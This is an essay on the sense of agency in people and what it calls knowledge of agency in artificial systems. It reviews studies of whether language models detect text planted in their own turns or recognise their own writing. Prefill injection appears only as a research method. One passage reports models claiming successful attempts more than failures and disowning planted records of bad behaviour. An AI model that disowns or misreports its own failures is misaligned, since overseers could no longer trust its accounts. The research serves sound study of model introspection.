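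Another experiment used a posthypnotic suggestion to make participants experience their key presses as involuntary. In highly responsive people who reported this experience, the tone's perceived time shifted less towards the key press than when they pressed it voluntarily. Moderately responsive people, who reported no such experience, showed no reduction. This is stronger evidence than a report alone, because a participant who only wanted to please the experimenters would also have had to fake a change of milliseconds. But as with other binding results, the smaller shift may come from participants estimating less precisely when they acted.

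### When feeling and knowledge separate

These people made different mistakes about what they had done:

| Case | Did she make the movement? | Did it feel like her own act? | Whom or what does she hold responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depersonalisation | Yes | Less than usual | Herself |
| Hypnotic suggestion | Yes | No | Herself, but not on purpose |
| Anarchic hand | Her hand moved against her intention | No | Her hand |
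| Delusion of control | Yes, as she intended | No | An outside force |
| Denial of paralysis | No | Apparently | Herself |

Hypnosis provides the best evidence that people can know they produced a movement without feeling that they did. Participants in the key-press experiment could press a key and report when they had pressed it, so they had usable information that the press was theirs, even while they experienced it as involuntary. According to the cold control theory, they lacked accurate awareness of their intention, which is a smaller deficit than not knowing who pressed the key. Depersonalisation is a more familiar example. The person reaching for the mug never doubted that the reach was hers, but she described feeling less in control, not completely without control.

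Anarchic hand is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mrs GP may have been right to deny that she took the ice cream herself. She knew that her hand had taken it, but she hadn't intended to take it and had tried to prevent it. Patients with delusions of control did intend their movements but say that someone else is responsible, so their explicit judgement is as mistaken as their feeling. The patients who corrected a distorted circle without noticing the distortion still had information about their movements that their motor systems could use. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on whether the patient must be able to use the information to say who acted, or whether it is enough for part of the nervous system to use it.

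Denial of paralysis is the strongest clinical evidence that people can also feel they acted when they did not, because anyone at the bedside can see that the arm is still. Further evidence comes from Huntington's disease, brain stimulation, and healthy people who claimed a replayed cursor as their own. In all of these cases, people also wrongly believe they acted, so they have a feeling of agency without knowledge of it. People who feel they acted while knowing they didn't are harder to find. The helping-hands participants come closest, since they almost certainly knew they couldn't control another person's arms, but their ratings of control were low and may not have reflected a feeling.

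This evidence relies heavily on what people say. When a patient says she knows she moved her arm but it didn't feel as if she did it, researchers have two reports and no direct access to the knowledge or the feeling. She may say "I know" only because it is the sensible conclusion, or say she felt nothing because she has no word for something faint. Behaviour can support a report, as when a patient restrains her anarchic hand, but it can't confirm the feeling. The evidence is therefore stronger for a separation between what people can do with information about their actions and what they report about those actions than for a separation between knowledge and feeling as inner states.

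The sense of agency and knowledge of agency do not always occur together in people, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A man with schizophrenia may tighten his grip on a cup at exactly the right moment and still say that someone else is moving his hand. The timing of his grip is evidence that his nervous system can predict the effects of his own movement, but finding out whether the movement feels like his requires asking him. This distinction also matters for what to call a similar ability in a machine.

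## Artificial systems that tell their own outputs from others'

A machine's ability to register what it caused does not imply that it feels in control. The simplest examples work much as the comparator model describes. They predict an input and compare the prediction with what arrives. In 2019 Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi proposed building a counterpart of the sense of agency into artificial agents. Roboticists had already built robots that learn to predict their own movements. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, describes how such robots can keep recalibrating these predictions against their sensors.

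### Predicting with and without the action

Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, builds on a method that Ye published earlier the same year. Two predictors guess what the agent will observe next. One receives a copy of the action the agent has just taken, and the other does not. If the action affected the observation, the first predictor should do better:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

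Suppose the agent's action raises a sensor reading. The predictor that receives the action as input is off by 0.1 and the other by 0.6, so the gain is 0.5. If something else raised the reading, including the action doesn't improve the prediction, and the gain is about zero.

Han's main agent consists of simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses. Its measure of agency averaged 0.93 for events it had caused and 0.34 for other events. When Han removed the copy of the action, the averages were 0.46 and 0.47, so the agent could no longer tell the two kinds of event apart.

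In another experiment, Han tested whether this information changes what an agent does later. One action brought an immediate benefit but caused harm after a delay. Two versions of the agent detected their own effects about equally well, with scores of 0.825 and 0.828 where chance was 0.5, but only one could use this information to make lasting changes to its behaviour. Both avoided the harmful action while they had a memory of past episodes. After Han erased that memory, the version that could make lasting changes still avoided the action in all 40 runs, while the other did not avoid it in any.

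Han designed these worlds to separate detection from learning, so the result shows that one can occur without the other, but not how often this happens. In the main experiment, the program also labeled each event by whose action it belonged to, and learning depended on this label as well as on the agent's own predictions.

### Words that come back as input

A language model's actions are the words it writes, and these become part of its input. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

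Anyone who controls this program can insert words the model didn't generate into the model's own turn in the conversation. The model continues from this inserted text, called a prefill, as it would from on-policy text, which it sampled itself. Nothing in the input marks the prefill as planted, so the model can only detect it from the words themselves and how well they fit what it was about to write.

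Two quantities help to measure this fit. The surprise of a token is higher the less probable the model considered it. Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread before a token is drawn:

surprise = −ln(probability of the token)

entropy = sum of probability × surprise over all possible tokens

Entropy and surprise are measured in nats when they are calculated with the natural logarithm. A model that gives two words a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gives one word 99% and another 1%, its entropy is only 0.06 nats, but the unlikely word would have a surprise of 4.6 nats.

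When a model samples its own words, their surprise on average equals the entropy of its predictions. A word inserted by someone else is often much more surprising. However, the model will itself sample a word it gave a 1% probability about once in a hundred times, so one surprising word doesn't prove that someone inserted it. If someone inserts exactly the words the model would have written, there is no mismatch to detect, just as when another person moves a cursor exactly as its user intended.

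Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text from the web and other sources. Post-training then teaches it to answer as a particular character, generally a helpful assistant. Pretraining does little to teach a base model to distinguish its own words from others', because the model's outputs never become its inputs during that stage.

### The word "bread"

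*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model checks its reply against its own earlier internal activity. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but planted a random word as the reply. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. When the word was "bread", Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it had been an accident.

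Lindsey then altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. To find a pattern for bread, he recorded the activations for a prompt asking about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this pattern to the activations while the model processed the sentence, before it reached the planted word. The wording of the conversation was the same, but the model now answered that it had meant to say "bread".

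Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a planted word. Models called the word an accident less often when he added the matching pattern before it. This drop held in comparison with both trials with no added pattern and trials with the pattern for a different word, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain it. Adding the matching pattern after the planted word had no similar effect.

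These conditions resemble Wegner's priority and consistency. As in the I Spy experiment, the experimenter supplied a fitting thought at the right moment, and something other than the subject caused the act. Opus 4.1's original answer was correct, but adding the pattern made it answer wrongly.

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and unreleased versions trained to refuse fewer requests. The drop was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but many of the others showed a smaller one. In a separate test, he added a pattern and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named it correctly about 20% of the time. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where no pattern was added. The 20% figure applies only to this test and not to detecting prefills, which depended on a different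 part of the network.

All of the prefill test's conditions used planted words, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would disown a word it had chosen itself. Lindsey also counted a reply as acceptance even when the model first said the word was intentional and then backed down, as it did in one "bread" example after giving a bizarre explanation for the word.

The pattern may also have led the model to associate the sentence with bread. The model could then have treated "bread" as a natural answer without consulting anything it had planned to say. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence accurately, but accurate copying doesn't rule out this association. He allows that a model might draw on anything from the raw text to its late-stage predictions. The experiment shows that the answer depended on earlier internal activity, but it doesn't establish that this activity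 was an intention.

### Greater certainty on its own text

The evidence in the bread test was the model's answer to a question. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for evidence that doesn't require asking the model anything. They report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on text from elsewhere.

The largest difference came from the least controlled comparison. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. But the web pages differed from the replies in subject and style, and they lacked the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat.

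A fairer test used replies to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama and four other post-trained models (Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi). Llama's entropy was lowest on its own replies. To check whether this was simply because Llama writes predictable prose, G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's replies. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own replies. If one model's prose were the easiest to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's replies.

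The difference grew with model size, from almost nothing in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 0.1–0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. According to the paper's summary, the three-to-four-fold ratio holds across size classes, but that can't be true of this comparison in the smallest models.

To find when the difference appears in training, G. and Lindsey measured successive versions of OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters:

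| Version | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| After training on example replies | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferences between replies | Lower in every format |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | Lower still |

The first two steps of post-training were enough to produce the difference, which is unexpected because neither requires the model to learn from text it has just generated. G. and Lindsey suggest that training makes the model's predictions more confident during the assistant's turn, so its own words there are less surprising to it. This low surprise would then make its next predictions more confident, and so on.

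They tested part of this explanation by adding words of different probability to a fixed text and measuring how the entropy changed at the next step:

relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprise − entropy) / entropy + b

If the entropy is 1 nat, the added word has a surprise of 3 nats, a is 0.1 and b is zero, entropy rises by 20%. The values of a were similar in chats and web text, but b was close to zero in web text and strongly negative in chats, so entropy in a chat tends to fall even when the word is no more surprising than expected. G. and Lindsey also altered the activations that track surprise, and entropy rose or fell accordingly. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although they don't know how the network makes the adjustment.

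Entropy may only show how familiar a text is. A model could predict its own prose confidently because post-training taught it that kind of prose, without registering that it wrote the text. The comparison with other models can't rule this out.

A further experiment partly answers the objection. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open requests, such as to think of a food and say why it was interesting, and collected 50 replies to each. The post-trained model chose from far fewer topics than the base model, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word. They then planted an opening about something else, such as haggis, which Llama had written earlier when asked to describe haggis. For all eight topics, entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the opening followed the open request than when it followed the request it was written for. The base model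 showed the reverse. Familiar style can't explain the difference, because the opening was the same in both cases. But the requests also differed in how much they specified about what should come next, so the difference may not be due only to the opening being planted.

### Reporting a prefill

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether researchers had written the start of its reply. They told it that the chance was 50%, and that it should answer the original question before giving its verdict. They suggested looking for abrupt changes of style and for an opening that didn't sound like its own voice.

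As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it writes later ones. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for an open request with those for a specific one. For example, if Llama had freely chosen to write about pizza, the results for its request might be replaced with those for a request to describe haggis. For all eight topics, making the replacement at some point in the reply caused the model to answer incorrectly that its reply had been prefilled.

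They also did the reverse for five topics where a planted opening had led the model to give the verdict "prefilled" with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Replacing the stored results with those for the matching request reduced this probability to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the others. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

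G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the replacement into two parts, one involving the activations that track entropy and surprise, and one involving everything else. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the whole effect. The explicit verdict therefore seems to use a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

The paper interprets the stored results as holding the model's intention, but they may only hold what the user asked. An outside reader who believed the request was to describe haggis would also be suspicious of a reply about pizza, without knowing what the writer intended. The experiment shows that the model compares its reply with information stored while reading the request, but not that this information is a plan.

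Intentional binding and direct ratings of agency often disagree in people, and G. and Lindsey's result looks similar. Psychologists could only compare people's scores on the two measures, whereas G. and Lindsey intervened inside a model and found that its explicit verdict could change without relying on the signals behind the implicit measure. Their evidence for separate mechanisms is more direct, though it comes from a handful of prompts and one model.

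The parallel also doesn't show that entropy is a machine counterpart of a feeling of agency. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and nothing in these experiments connects it to experience.

### How often newer models notice

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often more recent models detect planted text. They asked harmless questions, such as whether a model preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept those it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then planted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn, and asked it to answer "me" or "not me" to whether its previous text was its own.

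When the planted text contradicted its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It accepted most of the planted text as its own and never disowned text it had written, a bias in the same direction as people's in the joystick task. Its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, and with the most effective prompts it detected 95% of planted reasoning.

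Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model abandoned the planted preference and returned to its own, which they call resistance. Across models and conditions, resistance was almost unrelated to detection (r = 0.08). For Opus 4.5, the two came apart in 32% to 40% of cases:

| Where the text was planted | Said "not me" but followed it | Said "me" but abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
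| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The resistance shown in the last column is weak evidence that a model has registered who wrote something, though it may remind readers of the people who corrected a tilted line without noticing. A model that prefers independent games could return to that answer simply because it disagrees with the text in front of it, whoever wrote it. Models resisted far more when the planted text opposed their preference than when it supported it. Wang and colleagues found that differences in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while differences in preference mainly affected whether they went along with it.

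The results became harder to interpret when Wang and colleagues used longer records of models at work. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted records in which an assistant had behaved badly. The study included no comparable records that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, so it might have disowned any bad behaviour, including its own. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failures, much as people tend to claim actions that turned out well. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

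Some apparent detection was due to a formatting accident. The testing software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign of who had written the text. When Wang and colleagues removed the tags, the answers changed substantially. A model that relies on such tags can give the right answer in one test and fail in another with the same authors but no tags.

### Claiming text as a pirate or a dragon

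In prefill tests, the text in question is part of the current conversation. Researchers can also show a model a text in a new conversation and ask whether the model wrote it. The model then has no stored results from the time of writing. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this kind of recognition "amnesic" because the model has to judge from regularities in the text, whereas people may remember writing something.

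G. (2026, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*) tested how a model's claims of authorship depend on the character it is playing. He had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries as each persona and as its default Assistant, and G. recorded the probability that it would answer "Me" when asked who had written each one.

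| Judge | Writer | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

Each persona was more likely than any other to claim the text it had written, with an average probability of 0.78. But the pirate persona also almost always claimed the dragon's text, while the dragon persona usually denied writing the pirate's.

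Whether these answers are wrong depends on whether "Me" refers to the character or the model, since the same network wrote every summary in the table. If "Me" means the character, the Assistant was right to disown the pirate's text, and the pirate was wrong to claim the dragon's. If it means the model, the Assistant was wrong and the pirate was right. The model's answers as the Assistant are harder to defend when it claimed summaries by its base model about as confidently as its own, because the base model is an earlier version with different parameters.

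G. subtracted a persona's entropy on its own text from the Assistant's entropy on the same text. The larger the difference, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text as its own (r = −0.81). Low entropy alone was not enough, since the model almost never claimed famous passages it had memorised, such as lines of Shakespeare, even though its entropy on them was very low.

Personas far from the Assistant, such as the pirate, tended to claim text on which their own entropy was lower than the Assistant's. This comparison predicted their answers better than the earlier one did. G. tried other personas in place of the Assistant, and none predicted the answers as well. He suggests that the model may be weighing whether the current persona or the Assistant wrote the text. Small differences on each word could multiply quickly. If each of 20 words were 1.2 times as likely to come from the pirate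 as from the Assistant, the whole passage would be about 38 times as likely.

This explanation is speculative, as G. says. Most of his evidence is correlational and comes from one model. His method predicted the answers only moderately well for judges left out of the fitting (r = 0.47).

G. also altered activations related to entropy while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 by people. Before the change, the average probability of "Me" was 0.85 for the model's summaries and 0.16 for people's. Pushing the activations strongly in one direction raised both averages to about 0.99, and pushing them strongly in the other lowered both to about 0.05. These activations evidently affect the verdict, but in signal detection terms, the strong pushes greatly shifted the model's bias and eliminated its sensitivity, so it could no longer tell its own summaries from people's.

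### Style, length and familiarity

A model could do well in such tests by following a simple rule that happens to favour its own texts. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this possibility with code. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to standard programming problems. Each model then received solutions one at a time, a third of them its own, and labelled each as its own or not.

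A model that always answered "no" would have been right 66.7% of the time, so Barkhordar and Thapa averaged each model's accuracy on its own solutions with its accuracy on the others. Always answering "no" would score 50% on this measure. The 15 scores, one for each model on each set of problems, ranged from 49% to 58%.

The models seemed to do better when they chose their own solution from a pair, but only when the other solution came from certain models. Claude Haiku picked correctly in 83.9% of its pairs with DeepSeek and 31.5% of its pairs with GPT-5. Most models tended to pick the longer, better documented solution as their own. This helped Claude Haiku in its pairs with DeepSeek, whose solutions were shorter, but hurt its accuracy in pairs with GPT-5, whose solutions were longer. Across 14 pairings, accuracy rose with the share of pairs in which the model's own solution was longer (r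 = 0.93). GPT-5 recognised its own code in 81.9% of its pairs with Grok, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other documentation, standardised the layout and renamed variables, without changing what the code did. Ten of the twelve results they retested no longer differed reliably from chance. A classifier trained to identify the author could still do so for most of the altered solutions. The code therefore still contained information about authorship, but the models did not use it when asked.

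Studies of ordinary prose have also produced conflicting results. *Know Thyself* (2025) tested ten models on texts written by all ten. According to Barkhordar and Thapa's summary, accuracy was near chance, and the models attributed most texts to a few well-known model families. Barkhordar and Thapa also cite work on a smaller Llama model, which largely lost its ability to tell its own text from other models' when the texts were the same length. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models tend to claim text as their own when they judge it to be better, and that their success depends on the subject and on how the question is presented.

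These findings are compatible with G.'s high scores, because his model was distinguishing its own summaries from those written by people, which is probably easier than telling them from another chatbot's. It failed to tell its own outputs from those of its base model.

Models may also recognise their own writing in the same way they recognise other authors' writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models identify people from their writing and rate how familiar each name was. On anonymous reviews of conference papers, one model identified none of the reviewers it rated 0 for familiarity and 76% of those it rated 3. G. found that Llama could also identify famous writers from short passages, and that the processing involved shared features with the processing it used to recognise its own text.

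Recognition by style can still be reliable. A person who finds an old unsigned letter in her own handwriting has good evidence that she wrote it, even if she has forgotten doing so. But the rule "the longer one is mine" works only when the other author's text is shorter. To show that a model recognises something more specific, researchers need to vary the texts it must tell apart from its own and compare its performance with that of simple rules, as Barkhordar and Thapa did.

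A model's activations may also contain information about authorship that doesn't appear in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier on models' activations to identify summaries the models had written, and found the relevant signals in nearly every layer. But finding this information in the activations doesn't show that the model can use it to answer a question.

### What an outside observer could work out

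Even a correct report may not depend on anything private to the model. Geiping reviews a recurring objection that an outside observer could often give the same answer. If an assistant always prefers independent games and then abruptly praises blockbusters, a second model reading the conversation could suspect a prefill just as well as the assistant itself. Lindsey favours a definition from Song and colleagues, which requires a system's introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

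The bread experiment partly meets this objection. The wording of the conversation was the same with and without the added pattern, so an observer who had only the text would have had no reason to change her answer. The model did change its answer, so its answer must have depended on its internal activity. But the change made the model wrong, while the observer would have gone on saying, correctly, that "bread" looked out of place. The experiment therefore shows that the model used information that an outsider lacked, but not that this information made it more accurate than an outsider.

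Another worry is that a model may notice that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In Lindsey's test of injected thoughts, meaningless random patterns at high strength led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. This general sensitivity could help a model detect interference, but would not help it tell whether a particular word was its own. It explains the bread result less well, because the added pattern had to match the planted word in that experiment.

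Geiping also describes Singh and colleagues' argument that behaviour alone may never show that a model represents its own internal state as such, because an accurate report might come from a parallel process that happens to agree with that state.

Geiping trains models to report internal quantities that researchers can check. For example, a model might have to say which of its specialised components it used most for a given word. The text doesn't show the answer, and with 256 components, a guess would be right about once in 256 attempts. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

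He also trained models to report the entropy of their predictions and the probability they had given to the word that came next. That probability determines the word's surprise, which Llama did not seem to use in its explicit verdicts. If a model could report the probability reliably, it would have evidence about planted words that a reader with only the text would lack. But a low probability would not show whether someone had planted the word or the model had sampled an unlikely word itself.

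## Why the machine counterpart is called knowledge of agency

Psychologists studying people and researchers studying machines measure different things, but something could pass any of their tests through a process that nobody needs the word "feeling" to describe:

| Measure | What it records | Needs a report? | A process that would be enough to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: "mine" or "not mine" | What someone says she controlled | Yes, about agency | Comparing the dot on the screen with the hand |
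| People: intentional binding | When an action and its effect seemed to happen | Yes, but about time | Averaging two noisy time stamps |
| People: sensory attenuation | How strong a self-produced stimulus seemed | Yes, but about strength | Subtracting a prediction from the input |
| People: correcting a distorted line | The path of the hand | No | Steering by the error on the screen |
| Machines: agency gain | How much a copy of the action improves a prediction | No | Comparing the errors of two predictors |
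| Machines: entropy on their own text | How spread out the next predictions are | No | Growing more confident after unsurprising words |
| Machines: question about a prefill | Whether the model says the text is its own | Yes, about agency | Comparing the reply with stored information about the request |
| Machines: question about a text in a new conversation | Whether the model says it wrote the text | Yes, about agency | Recognising a style |

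Passing doesn't require a feeling of moving the dot, so a researcher who wants to infer that feeling from a pass needs a further reason. This doesn't rule out feeling in people or machines that pass. A woman who compares the dot with her hand, for example, may well feel that she is moving it.

Researchers have reason to treat people's descriptions of a sense of agency as evidence of experience, because they know the experience from their own case and their participants have similar brains and describe similar experiences. A language model's descriptions are weaker evidence, because it learned to write from people who describe their inner lives. Lindsey points out that this training shows models how to act like introspective agents, whether or not they are. In one of his tests, he added an activation pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an unexpected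 pattern related to loudness or shouting. It also described the pattern as "overly intense". Lindsey could verify that the model had detected and identified the pattern, but he warns that the rest of the description may be embellishment.

The argument for "knowledge" over "sense" has five steps:

1. Machine tests record whether a system distinguishes what it caused from what it did not, and sometimes whether it can say so.
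2. A system that does this reliably, and not by luck, has information about what it caused and can use it.
3. The claim that it also feels something needs another premise, one that links this kind of information to experience.
4. No such premise is generally accepted.
5. For now, a word that is neutral about feeling covers everything the tests support.

Some researchers do supply the missing premise. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) applies the word "mineness", the feeling of being the author of one's own actions, to machines. It relies on integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain cause-and-effect structure inside a system, and proposes that one could in principle use this structure to monitor the felt side of agency in any AI system. If the theory is right, a machine with the right structure could have a sense of agency in the full meaning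 of the phrase. But the evidence would be that structure, not the machine's success at disowning planted words. The premise is also open to dispute, because Desmond and Huneman, cited in the same paper, think that measures of integrated information are more straightforwardly measures of agency than of consciousness.

Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do, could offer a different premise, but they would still have to say which functions amount to feeling. Han's simulated agent detects its own effects by subtracting one prediction error from another, and most functionalists would presumably require more than that for feeling.

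### What the model knew about "bread"

Opus 4.1 correctly called the planted word "bread" an accident, and its answer depended on its earlier internal activity. This is some evidence that it had information that it hadn't chosen the word. The experiment doesn't show that the word felt foreign to the model, because a model that felt nothing could have given the same answer by the same computation.

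After Lindsey added the matching pattern, the model wrongly claimed the word as its own. "Sense of agency" could cover both this answer and the correct one it gave before, since a sense can be mistaken, but "knowledge of agency" can cover only the correct one. The wrong answer is a false judgement of agency, like those of people who claimed to control a replayed cursor.

Even the first answer may not be knowledge. Lindsey tested only planted words, so a model that disowned any word that looked out of place would have done just as well.

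Lindsey's own term is "introspective awareness", and he sets four conditions for it. First, the model's description of its internal state must be accurate. Second, the description must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded. Third, the state must influence the description internally, so a model that works out from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it does not qualify. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. If it has a thought about bread, for example, it must also have something like a thought about having that thought. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

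Knowledge of agency requires accuracy and some form of grounding, but not the other two conditions. A model that reliably recognised its own style would know without introspection that it had written a text, just as the woman who recognises her handwriting on an old letter knows that she wrote it. Saying that a model has knowledge of agency is therefore a weaker claim than Lindsey's and requires less evidence.

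### Other names for the ability

"Knowledge of agency" doesn't seem to be an established term in research on language models, so the case for using it depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

Wang and colleagues use "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish tampered from untampered text in its own turns. The name suits their experiments, but it doesn't apply to a robot arm or a person with a joystick, and "awareness" raises a question about experience that their tests don't settle. G. and Lindsey use "on-policy recognition", which is precise and neutral about feeling, but also applies only to systems that sample their actions from a policy. Their other term, "self-recognition", is too broad, because it also covers people recognising their own faces in photographs without having caused anything in the picture.

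In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied what they call self-authorship and found that the chat version of a small Llama model could reliably tell its own outputs from people's writing, but the base version could not. According to G. and Lindsey, the model's verdicts were only weakly related to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model overall. Wataoka and colleagues had found that models acting as judges prefer text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. G. and Lindsey suggest that the two findings are compatible because a model's explicit verdicts and its entropy depend on different mechanisms.

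The term "knowledge of agency" has this difficulty too. If one part of a network encodes who wrote a text but the part that produces the verdict doesn't use that information, it is unclear whether the model knows who wrote it. The same question arises for the man with schizophrenia who tightens his grip at the right moment while denying that he moves his hand. The term is clearest when the writer says what the system can use the information for, such as answering a question or correcting a movement.

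Most of the terms used in research on people refer to experience. Mylopoulos (2014), in *Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness*, lists "the phenomenology of agency", "control consciousness" and "action consciousness" alongside the sense of agency. She prefers "agentive awareness", meaning the conscious awareness of oneself as acting. Applied to a machine, none of these terms would be neutral about whether it has experience. The philosopher Charles Taylor's term "agent's knowledge" sounds closer, but it refers to a special kind of knowledge that only the agent has.

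### Knowing an action before it happens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this kind of knowledge "practical knowledge". In her book *Intention* (1957), she claimed that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. Newstead (2009) defends this claim in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*. Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge is "derived from the objects known", as when someone looks out of the window and sees rain.

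In Newstead's example, a teacher has planned what to write on the board and knows what she is going to write before she writes it. She can't have learned this from the movement of her hand, because her hand hasn't moved yet. Even once it moves, feedback from the muscles takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain. If she never manages to write the sentence, she didn't know that she was going to write it, but she wasn't wrong about what she meant to write.

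Practical knowledge also depends on how one describes the action. A person raising her arm knows that she is raising it, but not which muscles are contracting. Suppose someone asks a man why he is sawing a certain plank, and he answers that he did not know he was. On Anscombe's view, he was not sawing it intentionally under that description.

Newstead sets out a simpler attempt to explain all this, with intentions as causes, but regards it as foreign to Anscombe's approach. On this account, a woman knows that she is going to do something if she intends to do it, such intentions reliably lead to the action in her situation unless something intervenes, and she is aware of both her intention and her situation. For Anscombe, the link between intending and doing is more than reliable, because if people's intentions did not normally lead to the matching actions, nobody could identify them as those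 intentions.

Prefill tests measure ordinary rather than practical knowledge, because the model judges whether text that already exists came from itself. G. and Lindsey found that Llama's topic was largely settled before it wrote its first word, which might come closer to practical knowledge. If a stored plan to write about pizza both produced a reply about pizza and let the model report its topic in advance, that would at least resemble the simpler, causal version of practical knowledge. But G. and Lindsey did not ask Llama what it was about to write, and the stored information may have been only a record of the request.

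A prefill is also the kind of intervention that the second condition excludes. A model that relied only on its plan would believe it had begun a reply about pizza when the reply began with haggis, and it could discover the mistake only by reading the text. "Practical knowledge" would therefore be the wrong name for what these tests measure, though it might suit a future test of whether models can say what they are about to do.

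### Could "sense" do the job?

One could speak of a machine's sense of agency, since the word "sense" doesn't always imply feeling. People say that a smoke detector senses smoke without meaning that it feels anything. Geiping called his paper on models that report their own internal quantities *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss defined even the human feeling of agency as a registration.

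Readers who learned the phrase "sense of agency" from psychology experiments on people will expect it to refer to an experience. A writer can correctly use it for a function in machines if she says so clearly, but that would add a third meaning to a phrase that already has two. Carruthers noted that, since 2008, researchers have used it for judgements as well as feelings, so two researchers can use the same words and mean different things.

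A deeper objection draws on Mylopoulos, who argues that even people have no sensory experience of their own agency. The philosopher Tim Bayne defends the opposing view, that people have a sensory system for agency much as they have one for damage to their limbs. He appeals to anarchic hand. He thinks patients such as Mrs GP disown the hand's movements because they experience them as merely happening, instead of having the usual experience of doing them.

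Mylopoulos replies that having an experience in illness doesn't show that people have the opposite experience in health. People feel pain when something is wrong, but it doesn't follow that they experience painlessness the rest of the time. In her alternative explanation, the patients disown the movements because they know that they can't stop the hand and that what it does conflicts with what they want.

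Bayne's second argument is that the sense of agency, like perception, can resist a change in belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Bayne thinks that a patient who came to believe that her anarchic hand's actions were her own would likewise still not experience them as hers, and he takes this resistance to belief as a mark of perception. Mylopoulos answers that nobody has shown that the patient's experience would stay the same, and that resistance to belief might not be limited to perception. Her own argument is that a sensory experience of agency would have to belong either to a known sense, such as vision or the sense of limb position, or to a new one, and that neither proposal works.

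Even if Mylopoulos is right, people who sense their agency can still be contrasted with machines that only know about it, because the "sense" in "sense of agency" doesn't have to involve a sense organ. She accepts that acting may have a distinctive feel that comes from non-sensory states. Her subject throughout is conscious awareness, which tests have not established in machines. Her argument is a reason to look for a better name for the human experience, but not to extend the present name to machines.

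### Is "knowledge" too strong?

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, but most would say that nobody can know something false and that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Anyone who says a machine has knowledge therefore has to show that its verdicts are true and that luck doesn't explain them. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard philosophical definitions and worked out versions that could apply to language models. They also found inconsistencies and gaps in how language technology researchers use the concept.

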